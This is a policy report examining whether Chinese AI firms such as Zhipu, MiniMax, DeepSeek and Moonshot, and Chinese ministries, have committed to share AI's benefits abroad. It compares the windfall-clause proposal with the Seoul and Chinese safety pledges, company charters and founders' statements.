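# Chinese AI Companies, the Chinese State and Commitments to Share the Benefits of AI Abroad

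## What a benefit-sharing commitment is, and who the Chinese actors are

In AI, benefit sharing means passing on part of the gains from the technology to people who neither own nor control it. The gains may be money, use of AI models, computing power or know-how. The idea has drawn attention because a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, while most of the world's people live elsewhere. Chinese officials often speak of AI whose benefits all countries share, and Chinese companies give away some of the strongest models in the world. It is harder to establish whether any of these companies has taken on a duty to share the gains, and the answer depends on what counts as a commitment.

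*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing broadly as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. These efforts include subsidies, lower prices in poor countries, and foreign aid funded by taxes on AI profits. A benefit-sharing commitment is narrower. It is a statement in which a named party takes on a duty to share these benefits, rather than only endorsing the idea.

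A safety pledge differs from a benefit-sharing commitment because it concerns harm. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 may spend a lot on testing their models, but a company could fully honour such a pledge without sharing any of its earnings.

Development aid moves resources across borders, and it can be a channel for benefit sharing if a government ties it to what AI earns, but governments usually don't. The donor sets the budget for its own reasons, and a training course for foreign officials costs the same however well the donor's AI companies are doing. Aid also shows that countries often fall short of a promise nobody can enforce. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, exceeded it in 2023.

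Ordinary sales are the hardest case to distinguish from benefit-sharing, because buyers gain from them too. When the Beijing company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged $2 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer in Nairobi may save a lot of money by using it, but Moonshot is competing for customers and can raise the price whenever it likes. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also distinguish benefits that spread passively through markets from benefits that someone sets out to share. Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that markets might spread the benefits well enough to make commitments redundant. They also calculate that in early 2025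 a year of ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

### Why the timing of the promise matters

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits they earn. Firms would make the promise while it is still cheap, before any single firm has a serious prospect of earning such profits. In their example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the long wait and the 99% chance that the firm never owes anything, they estimated that the promise would cost it about $650 million in present terms. That is a little over one and a half times what the drugmaker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

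Once the firm has won, the same promise costs the full $488 billion a year. The firm can still give at that point, but it chooses the amount and the recipients, and can stop at any time.

Each signatory owes a share of its own profits only, so if nine firms sign and a tenth that didn't sign earns the windfall, no firm owes anything. The nationality of the signatories therefore matters. Promises from every American laboratory would be worth very little if a company in Beijing or Hangzhou earned the windfall.

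It is less clear how much depends on firms signing before they know each other's capabilities. Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) built a formal model of the decision to join and found that firms joined more often when the competition was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw even after learning each other's capabilities. That is encouraging, but the result is about modelled firms, and the nearest real case is evidence to the contrary. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit. By early 2025, according to press reports that Dennis and colleagues cite, it was planning to drop this structure to attract investors.

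### The windfall clause, step by step

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in a longer report, also called *The Windfall Clause*. The trigger is a firm's annual pre-tax profit, including its subsidiaries' profit, as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Using GWP instead of a dollar amount keeps the threshold meaningful if AI makes the whole economy grow. A body such as the World Bank would supply the GWP figure.

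The amount due then rises in brackets, as with income tax. A firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything beyond. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. The 1% bracket raises comparatively little. It is meant to start payments early, which gives the recipient some practice and makes it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding. The report offers these numbers only as an illustration.

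For 2026 the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* puts world output at about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. A firm whose profits equalled 2% of that, some $2.5 trillion, would owe the following:

| Slice of profit | Size of slice | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | $126 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,137 billion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 2% | $1,263 billion | 20% | $252.6 billion |
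| Total | $2,526 billion | | $264.0 billion |

The total is a little over 10% of the firm's profits. A firm that made $100 billion in profit, several times what the Chinese technology group Alibaba has made in any year, would owe nothing.

In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits large enough to reach the second bracket. Apple's were about 0.06% of GWP. The AI boom has since raised profits at Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, which had net income of $65.3 billion in a single quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026. At that rate Nvidia would earn about $261 billion a year and owe 1% of the part above $126 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion. No company is close to the 20% bracket, which begins at about $1.26 trillion.

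The money goes to a "distributor", an organisation that signs the contract as the other party and then spends the funds or passes them on. The distributor's design is the least finished part of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default, but they leave open whether to divide the money equally among states or by population, and whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner.

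The commitment is a contract, which raises the question of whether company directors may sign away so much. The report argues that directors of American firms may, because courts in Delaware, where many large corporations have their legal seat, should judge the decision by its expected cost at the time of signing, which is low. It compares the commitment to stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive options in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million, and they later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Dennis and colleagues are less confident, because the sums due above the threshold could outweigh any gain in reputation and so give shareholders grounds for complaint.

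The report discusses China only briefly. It cites Article 5 of the Company Law as it then stood, under which companies were to "bear social responsibilities", and tax deductions for corporate donations. The social-responsibility wording was aspirational and unenforceable, and the report stresses that none of its authors is an expert in Chinese law. Still, it interprets Chinese company law as encouraging corporate giving more actively than Delaware law does, so a Chinese developer could not easily argue that the law forbids such a promise.

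Evasion is a more serious worry. A firm might shift profits to an affiliate outside the contract, or use accounting to stay below a threshold. Consolidated accounts address some of this, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone cannot stop a firm determined to evade it. They also grant that taxation might be preferable overall, but argue that persuading a few firms is easier than winning political majorities, and that tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it. The last point matters to people outside China, since a Chinese tax on AI profits would give them no claim on the money.

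### What there is to share, and five questions to ask

Dennis and colleagues sort the benefits that could be shared, of which money is only one, by stage of production. *Resources* are the computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods used to build AI. States could, for instance, pool computers for foreign researchers, much as European countries pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN. *Access* means use of the finished systems through an app, an API (a connection to a model that stays on the provider's servers) or a download. *Proceeds* are the profits and tax revenues from AI. A company could hand over profits as cash or shares, and a government could pay tax revenues into an international fund.

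These options differ in how much control the provider keeps. A provider can cut off API access or cloud computing at any time, and Dennis and colleagues warn that this could leave a country that had planned around such help more vulnerable than if it had never received any. A provider could also use the threat of withdrawal to extract political concessions. It can't take back a model that has been downloaded, which protects the recipient but is dangerous if the model turns out to have harmful abilities. Cash is the most flexible option, since recipients can spend it on things unrelated to AI. The usefulness of resources and access depends on what the recipient already has. Computing power does little for a country without engineers, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

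Any text that seems to promise a share of AI's gains therefore raises five questions: who is bound, what triggers the duty, what is shared, who receives it, and how it is enforced. The windfall clause needs a signatory, a trigger, a distributor and a contract, and it assumes that money is what will be shared. Dennis and colleagues show that this cannot be taken for granted, and their warnings about broken promises show why enforcement matters. The table compares the clause with the mission of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, to "ensure AI benefits everyone".

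| Question | Windfall clause | Google DeepMind's mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Each firm that signs | The company, morally at most |
| What triggers the duty? | Yearly pre-tax profit above 0.1% of GWP | Nothing specified |
| What is shared? | 1%, 20% or 50% of the profit in each bracket | Undefined "benefits" |
| Who receives it? | A distributor, for people worldwide | "Everyone" |
| What makes it hold? | A contract with the distributor | Reputation |

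Sharing can still be valuable when the answer to one question is poor. For example, a company that never promised to publish a model has no duty to do so, but if it publishes one anyway, the people who download it keep their copies.

### The Chinese companies and ministries

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM family of models. By mid-2026, its GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out many programming steps by itself, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models, a video generator and consumer chat apps. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they publish accounts and answer to outside shareholders.

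DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng started in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. Its R1 model made it famous worldwide in January 2025. Moonshot, a start-up also founded in 2023, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) describes the nervousness the model caused in Silicon Valley.

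Alibaba is a much larger and older company, and AI is one of its businesses alongside online retail and cloud computing. It makes the Qwen models. The investor Tunguz noted a preview of Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of Kimi K3's release. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot and MiniMax, so part of any windfall at those companies would go to Alibaba's shareholders.

All five are private-sector companies, although state-backed funds have invested in some of them, including Zhipu. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents the government in most talks abroad, including negotiations over UN resolutions, summit declarations and treaties. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shape industrial policy, including its international side. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services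 at home and takes part in AI diplomacy. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, and the China International Development Cooperation Agency coordinates aid. Any of these bodies can offer state-funded training or computing time, but committing a share of Moonshot's profits would require either Moonshot's own signature or a Chinese law.

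### How close the Chinese models were in December 2026

On December 3, the best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are free to download, was about three months behind the best model on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

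This kind of lag grows each day until the next release. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, based on data through about the middle of the year.

Other measures give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026), and Raschka's December scores are about 8% apart. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened again. The measured gap depends heavily on the test and on who released a model last. Willison reported that at its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's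 GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on another Artificial Analysis index, with only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead. Moonshot's place at the front does not look secure within China either. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists recent models from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi among those Kimi had just overtaken.

Public scores may overstate the Chinese position because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same levels earlier with models they kept private. A company could also lead in capability without earning a windfall if it gives its best model away. Even so, the lag is only a few months, so nobody drafting a commitment in 2026 could leave out the Chinese companies and be confident that it covered the eventual leader.

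## Safety pledges that Chinese companies have signed

The main international AI pledge that Chinese developers have signed is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. It is one of the few texts that both Chinese and American developers have signed, and one line of it concerns what AI should do for the world.

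### What the Seoul commitments require

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it deals with severe risks from its most advanced models. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes".

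Outcome 1 covers risk and takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Each signatory promises to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. It also promises to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It must describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. In the fifth paragraph, it promises to keep investing in its ability to do all this.

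Outcome 2, a single paragraph on accountability, commits the company to assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the earlier promises. Outcome 3, on openness, commits it to reporting publicly on how it is carrying out the first six paragraphs, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as academics and governments take part in assessing its risks.

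Under Outcome 3, companies do share information about risk. Details too sensitive to publish should still go to "trusted actors", but the only ones the paragraph names are the government of the country where the company has its headquarters and any body that government appoints. Zhipu would therefore be expected to give these details to the Chinese government, while a Kenyan ministry whose citizens use Zhipu's models could not insist on more than the public version.

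The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model is three months behind the leader could argue that it has no frontier model, and so has little to assess. This reading would be strained, since the governments invited such companies to sign, but it fits the wording.

### The line about the world's greatest challenges

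In addition to the numbered paragraphs, the signatories agree to follow eight "current best practices". Most of these are safety measures. The companies pledge to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), work toward sharing information, guard unreleased model weights against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also pledge to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, report what their models can and can't do, and prioritise research on risks to society. The eighth practice is to develop and deploy frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges".

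This is the closest the Seoul text comes to a benefit clause. It binds companies by name, which is more than most statements about AI for humanity do, but it does poorly on the other four questions. No event triggers the duty, so a signatory owes the same before and after it becomes enormously profitable. Companies also don't have to give anything away. A company that used its model to design a malaria drug and sold the drug at full price would keep the promise just as well as one that gave the drug away. The line doesn't name any recipients either, since it mentions "the world" only to say where the challenges are.

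Enforcement is weaker for the best practices than for the rest of the document. All the commitments are voluntary, but a company that falls short on its risk thresholds has to report publicly on what it is doing about them. That duty covers only paragraphs I to VI, which do not include the best practices. A signatory that does nothing about the world's greatest challenges therefore does not have to disclose it.

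### Who signed, and when

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. The UK government emphasized Zhipu's participation, saying in its press release that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to release models whose risks they could not control.

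The organisers wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw that a pledge without China's developers would be of limited use. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, cautions against assuming that the companies stayed away for lack of interest.

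Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory when Singer published his article on January 28, 2025, but more organisations joined on February 7, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The investor Kai-fu Lee founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models. Many accounts still give Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory.

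The new signatories were added three days before the Paris summit opened. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the change to the signatory list on the official website. The organisers did little to publicise it, which may be why so many later accounts missed it. The list now has twenty companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on it.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

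China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has the English text and lists the first seventeen signatories, which include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and the state-owned operator China Mobile. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments also signed this pledge, though MiniMax appears under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology. Moonshot was not among the seventeen.

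The pledge has six articles. Singer shows that it strongly resembles the Seoul text, with identical language in places, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it. The table pairs each article with the closest part of that text.

| Article | What the company promises | Nearest part of the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| I | A safety team with a named leader, "realistic" risk baselines, and suitable precautions when it releases open-source models | Paragraphs on risk and accountability, but without a line on open source |
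| II | Red-teaming before each release or update, with tests in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Best practice on red-teaming |
| III | Protection of training data against tampering, and of users' data against leaks | None |
| IV | Security tests and emergency plans for the hardware and software that AI runs on | Best practice on cybersecurity, which mainly concerns model weights |
| V | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's abilities and limits | Paragraph VII and the best practice on reporting |
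| VI | Research on frontier risks, open publication of the findings, and AI that helps with society's most pressing challenges | Best practices on societal risks and on the world's greatest challenges |

The largest omission from the Chinese pledge is the core of the Seoul text, a promise to name a level of danger at which the company would stop, and to stop if it reaches that level. Companies that sign the Chinese pledge set their own risk baselines but make neither promise. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

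The Chinese text contains even less about benefits than the Seoul one. None of its six articles mentions foreign users, developing countries or the distribution of gains. The preamble refers to "technological dividends", but only as something AI is already generating across the world, and to the global community as a group whose trust the companies hope to earn. Singer writes that both pledges promise to use frontier models on global challenges. This is a generous reading of the Chinese pledge, because Article VI concerns challenges "faced by society", and a company could fulfil it entirely within China.

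The pledge may matter more than its soft wording suggests because of who backs it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments, and Singer points out that the alliance's earlier work has turned into law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge, which became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A benefit clause in a document of this kind would therefore have a better chance of becoming binding than a similar clause in a Western voluntary pledge, but the December 2024 commitments did not include one.

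### A line on the "intelligence divide"

The next version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, went a little further. CAICT presented it with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They released it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. The text is available in Chinese and English on Secrss (2025), a Chinese information security website.

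Six of its seven articles closely follow the 2024 pledge, though the sixth adds a passage on the misuse of frontier systems. The seventh, on international cooperation, is new. In its first half, on safety, companies pledge to join global discussions and exchange experience in assessing and preventing risks. In the second half, they pledge to fulfil their social responsibilities through science communication, AI education and skills training, "with a focus on bridging the global intelligence divide".

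This is the first item in either Chinese pledge that resembles benefit sharing, because skills can be passed from one party to another. But the Chinese wording, 助力弥合智能鸿沟 ("help bridge the intelligence divide"), lacks the English version's word "global", so the divide could be between rich and poor countries or between richer and poorer parts of China. Similarly, the English preamble speaks of winning the trust of the international community, while the Chinese has only 社会, "society". Foreign readers therefore get a somewhat more international promise than Chinese readers do. The article's heading mentions international cooperation in both languages, however, so the international emphasis does not come only from the translation.

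Even under the English wording, the duty is weak. It does not specify when a company must act or how much it must do, so a free online course could satisfy it. It is also unclear who is bound by the article. The 2024 pledge listed seventeen companies, but the published framework lists none and is presented as an initiative of the network's members.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the framework as a second round of commitments and calls the absence of DeepSeek and other important companies conspicuous. This probably makes too much of their absence, because if the text has no company signatures, Alibaba's is missing too. CAICT said its next step was to work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing, which sounds more like a follow-up to the 2024 pledge than a new pledge that companies had declined to join.

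### Whether the signatories published their frameworks

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. So none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise, while twelve of the seventeen others had. Three companies is a small sample, and MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only days before the deadline, but they had since had ten months to publish.

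Zhipu has changed its account of whether it has published a framework. In a survey published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, the company said that its framework was published and being implemented. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records this answer without a link to any document. When the institute asked again a year later for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu chose the option that it had no official framework published yet. The company may have counted an internal document in 2025 or selected the wrong answer by mistake. METR's list and the 2026 answer both suggest that Zhipu has never had a public framework, so the 2025 answer shouldn't be used as evidence of compliance.

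Despite the missing document, Zhipu reported several safety measures in the 2026 survey. It said it can withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and has contacts with government agencies for particular kinds of risk. It also said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing fast and much was still uncertain. Nobody outside the company has verified these answers, but Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the index to answer the survey.

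Developers can test for the worst case by training a copy of a model to be good at something dangerous, as a malicious user could do with a downloaded Chinese model. In its 2025 survey answers, Zhipu reported such tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. In 2026 it reported them only for deception and autonomy, the risks that a model misleads its developers or acts outside their control. The survey doesn't explain the change, which could reflect a different model, a different reading of the question, or less testing.

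| Company | Signed in Seoul series | Among first signatories of Chinese pledge | Public safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | Yes | None by mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | Yes | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | Yes | None by December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | None by mid-2026 |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | None by mid-2026 |
| Moonshot | No | No | None by December 2025 |

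The Chinese pledge doesn't call for companies to publish a framework, so DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't break it by not publishing one. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Chinese companies work under binding rules that have no close equivalent in voluntary Western practice. For example, providers of generative AI must remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. The institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' marks largely reflected these rules rather than the companies' own initiative. However, this kind of information goes to the Chinese state and not to users in other countries.

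Zhipu scored 0.88 out of 4.3 in the index, a D-. Anthropic came first of the nine companies with only 2.66, and Mistral, a French company that also signed in Seoul and published no framework, came last with 0.33.

The American signatories published safety frameworks, which fewer of the Chinese signatories did, but then loosened them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding promises of its own with industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in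 its place.

### The company commitments at New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 led to new company pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced and leading frontier companies endorsed. Under the first of the two commitments, companies help produce evidence on how people use AI that governments can use to make policy, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns evaluations of AI in many languages, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit*.

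These pledges come closer to meeting the needs of people outside rich countries than anything agreed in Seoul. A developer that never tests its model in Tamil or Swahili may not notice that it gives bad medical advice in those languages, and a labour ministry can plan better if it knows which jobs AI is affecting. But the companies pledged to share only knowledge about their products, not money, computing power or cheaper access.

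No Chinese company is known to have joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named Indian participants such as Sarvam and Soket and referred to the rest only as "leading frontier AI companies". That phrase could in principle include a Chinese developer, so a complete list of signatories might show that one joined. Vaishnaw presented the initiative as a perspective on AI governance led by the Global South. Chinese diplomacy also claims to speak for the Global South, so the absence of any Chinese developer would be a notable gap.

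### Signing and sharing

Signing a safety pledge is a poor predictor of whether a company shares its models. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, yet anyone can download their models. Anthropic signed and published the framework that reviewers in the 2026 index rated highest, but it keeps its models on servers it controls. Zhipu also signed but published no framework, and it gives models away.

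Keeping safety promises can even reduce what companies share abroad. Under the fourth paragraph of the Seoul commitments, a developer must hold back a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds. This matters most for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released. If MiniMax took the commitment seriously and found that its next model could help someone build a biological weapon, it would have to withhold the weights. That might well be the right decision, but people abroad would miss out on a free model.

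Three Chinese developers joined a pledge organised by two foreign governments, on the same terms as their American competitors, and Beijing did not stop them. A general inability to sign foreign pledges is therefore unlikely to explain why no Chinese company has signed a windfall clause or something like it. A simpler explanation, at least for the summits, is that neither the Seoul commitments nor the two New Delhi pledges contain a promise about profits, so the companies that signed them, Google as well as Zhipu, had no such promise to accept or refuse.

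The record since Seoul should worry anyone who wants companies to pledge to share AI's benefits as well. A safety framework takes some staff time and causes a little embarrassment, yet three Chinese signatories still hadn't produced one ten months after the deadline. American companies did produce theirs, but several revised the most demanding parts once they became inconvenient. A promise to give away billions of dollars would come under far greater pressure. This is a good argument for the signed contract in O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, which would be with a distributor that could take the company to court.

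## What Chinese companies say about their own profits and purpose

A company could bind itself to share its profits in its articles of association, which set out who controls it and who gets its money. Zhipu's articles are public because its shares trade in Hong Kong. The June 2026 version, *章程* (2026), has 209 articles and includes no cap on investors' returns, no stake for a charity and no promise to the public.

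### Where Zhipu's profits go

Under Article 151, Zhipu first covers its earlier losses and puts 10% of its after-tax profit into a reserve. It may stop once the reserve reaches half of its registered capital of RMB 44.6 million, so the required reserve is at most about RMB 22 million (some $3 million). Shareholders can vote to hold back more. The rest belongs to them in proportion to their shares, as does anything left over if the company closes and has paid its staff, taxes and debts.

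The company's stated purpose, in Article 14, is to make machines think like people, pursue Chinese innovation in large models and speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The article mentions hundreds of millions of users as people the models will reach, but gives them no claim on the company's earnings. Article 11 makes the document binding on the company, its shareholders, directors and senior managers, but only the company and its shareholders can sue under it. An outsider, such as a clinic in Peru, could not sue to enforce even a more ambitious purpose.

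Zhipu could still probably sign something like a windfall clause under its present articles if its shareholders agreed. The board may make donations within limits that shareholders set, and a very large donation would need a simple majority of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. Writing a profit share into the articles would take two thirds of the votes.

Knowledge Atlas, however, plans to spend most of the money it raises on its models. The prospectus for its January 2026 listing (Knowledge Atlas, 2025), issued under its English name at the time, Zhipu, assigned about 70% of the net proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, to research on large models. It split the rest equally among the company's cloud platform, partnerships and investments, and working capital. For a second listing in Shanghai, *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (Knowledge Atlas, 2026) budgets RMB 15 billion,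 including RMB 12 billion for models, and directs any surplus to the main business. It also includes a three-year dividend plan for shareholders.

Zhipu (Z.AI) has no profits to share yet. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a loss of RMB 2.07 billion on revenue of RMB 954 million, with research spending more than twice the revenue. But O'Keefe and colleagues thought a promise to share profits would be cheapest to make at this stage, so the losses don't explain why Zhipu hasn't made one.

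### Who owns MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot

MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company with two classes of shares, and its Class B shares carry extra votes except on certain reserved matters. According to its draft listing document, its founder, Yan Junjie, and the other controlling shareholders hold 74.1 million Class B shares. The company is not known to have a profit cap or a charitable shareholder, and a prospectus would have to disclose either one because of its importance to investors. The spending plan in MiniMax's *Global Offering* covers its products and sets aside about 10% of the proceeds, HK$382 million, for working capital and general purposes. A founder with this much control could push through a promise to share profits and repeal it just as easily.

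DeepSeek publishes neither its articles of association nor its accounts, so the evidence comes from company registrations and the press. Until 2026 its money came from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*), and it had no outside investors to satisfy. Within months it had reportedly taken outside investment. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (Liu 2026) adds up two funding rounds worth about RMB 156.5 billion, based on media reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed. The second raised about RMB 105.5 billion and valued the company at about RMB 615.5 billion.

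The new investors did not get control of DeepSeek. They put their money into a partnership that holds shares in the company, and Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the partnership. Tencent and the battery maker CATL are the largest of the 31 partners, with 9.6% of the partnership each, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom are also partners. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* also describes powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. According to the reports that Liu cites, state capital supplied 27% of the second round. At the reported valuation, that buys between 4% and 5% of DeepSeek, a stake that can earn dividends but is far too small to control the company.

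Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek. According to recent reports, the company has hired a bank and aims to list in Shanghai in 2027. If it files a prospectus, outsiders will be able to check its profit rules for the first time.

Moonshot is also private. Alibaba owned about 36% of the company, according to Alibaba's accounts for the year to March 2024, and other shareholders have joined in later funding rounds. No cap on shareholders' returns is publicly known.

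### AI for everyone, in the founders' words

Liang has come closest to describing a limit on profit. When the Chinese business outlet 36Kr asked him in a July 2024 interview why DeepSeek had cut its prices so sharply, he said the company's principle was neither to sell at a loss nor to make exorbitant profits, and that everyone should be able to afford AI. He also described open-source release as more a matter of culture than of business. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that by 2026 Liang was repeatedly telling investors he remained committed to pursuing AGI.

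There is no reason to think Liang was insincere in 2024, and DeepSeek's prices were low. But a pricing principle stated in an interview is not binding. Liang did not say what price he would consider exorbitant, and customers have no claim if he changes his mind. Investors who have since put in over RMB 150 billion will expect a return.

MiniMax's mission is "Intelligence with Everyone", according to the company profile in Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Files for Hong Kong IPO*. In the summary of its listing document, MiniMax presents "intelligence for everyone" as a result of its technical strengths, so the phrase describes the product, and a company could fulfil it by selling subscriptions to anyone who can pay.

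Zhipu ends the business outlook in its interim results with a similar hope, that "everyone can benefit from universal access to intelligence". But it roughly doubled its average API price over the first eight months of 2026. In its results for 2025, it told shareholders that its technical lead had given it "core pricing power". Even if access is open to everyone, fewer people will be able to afford it at a high price.

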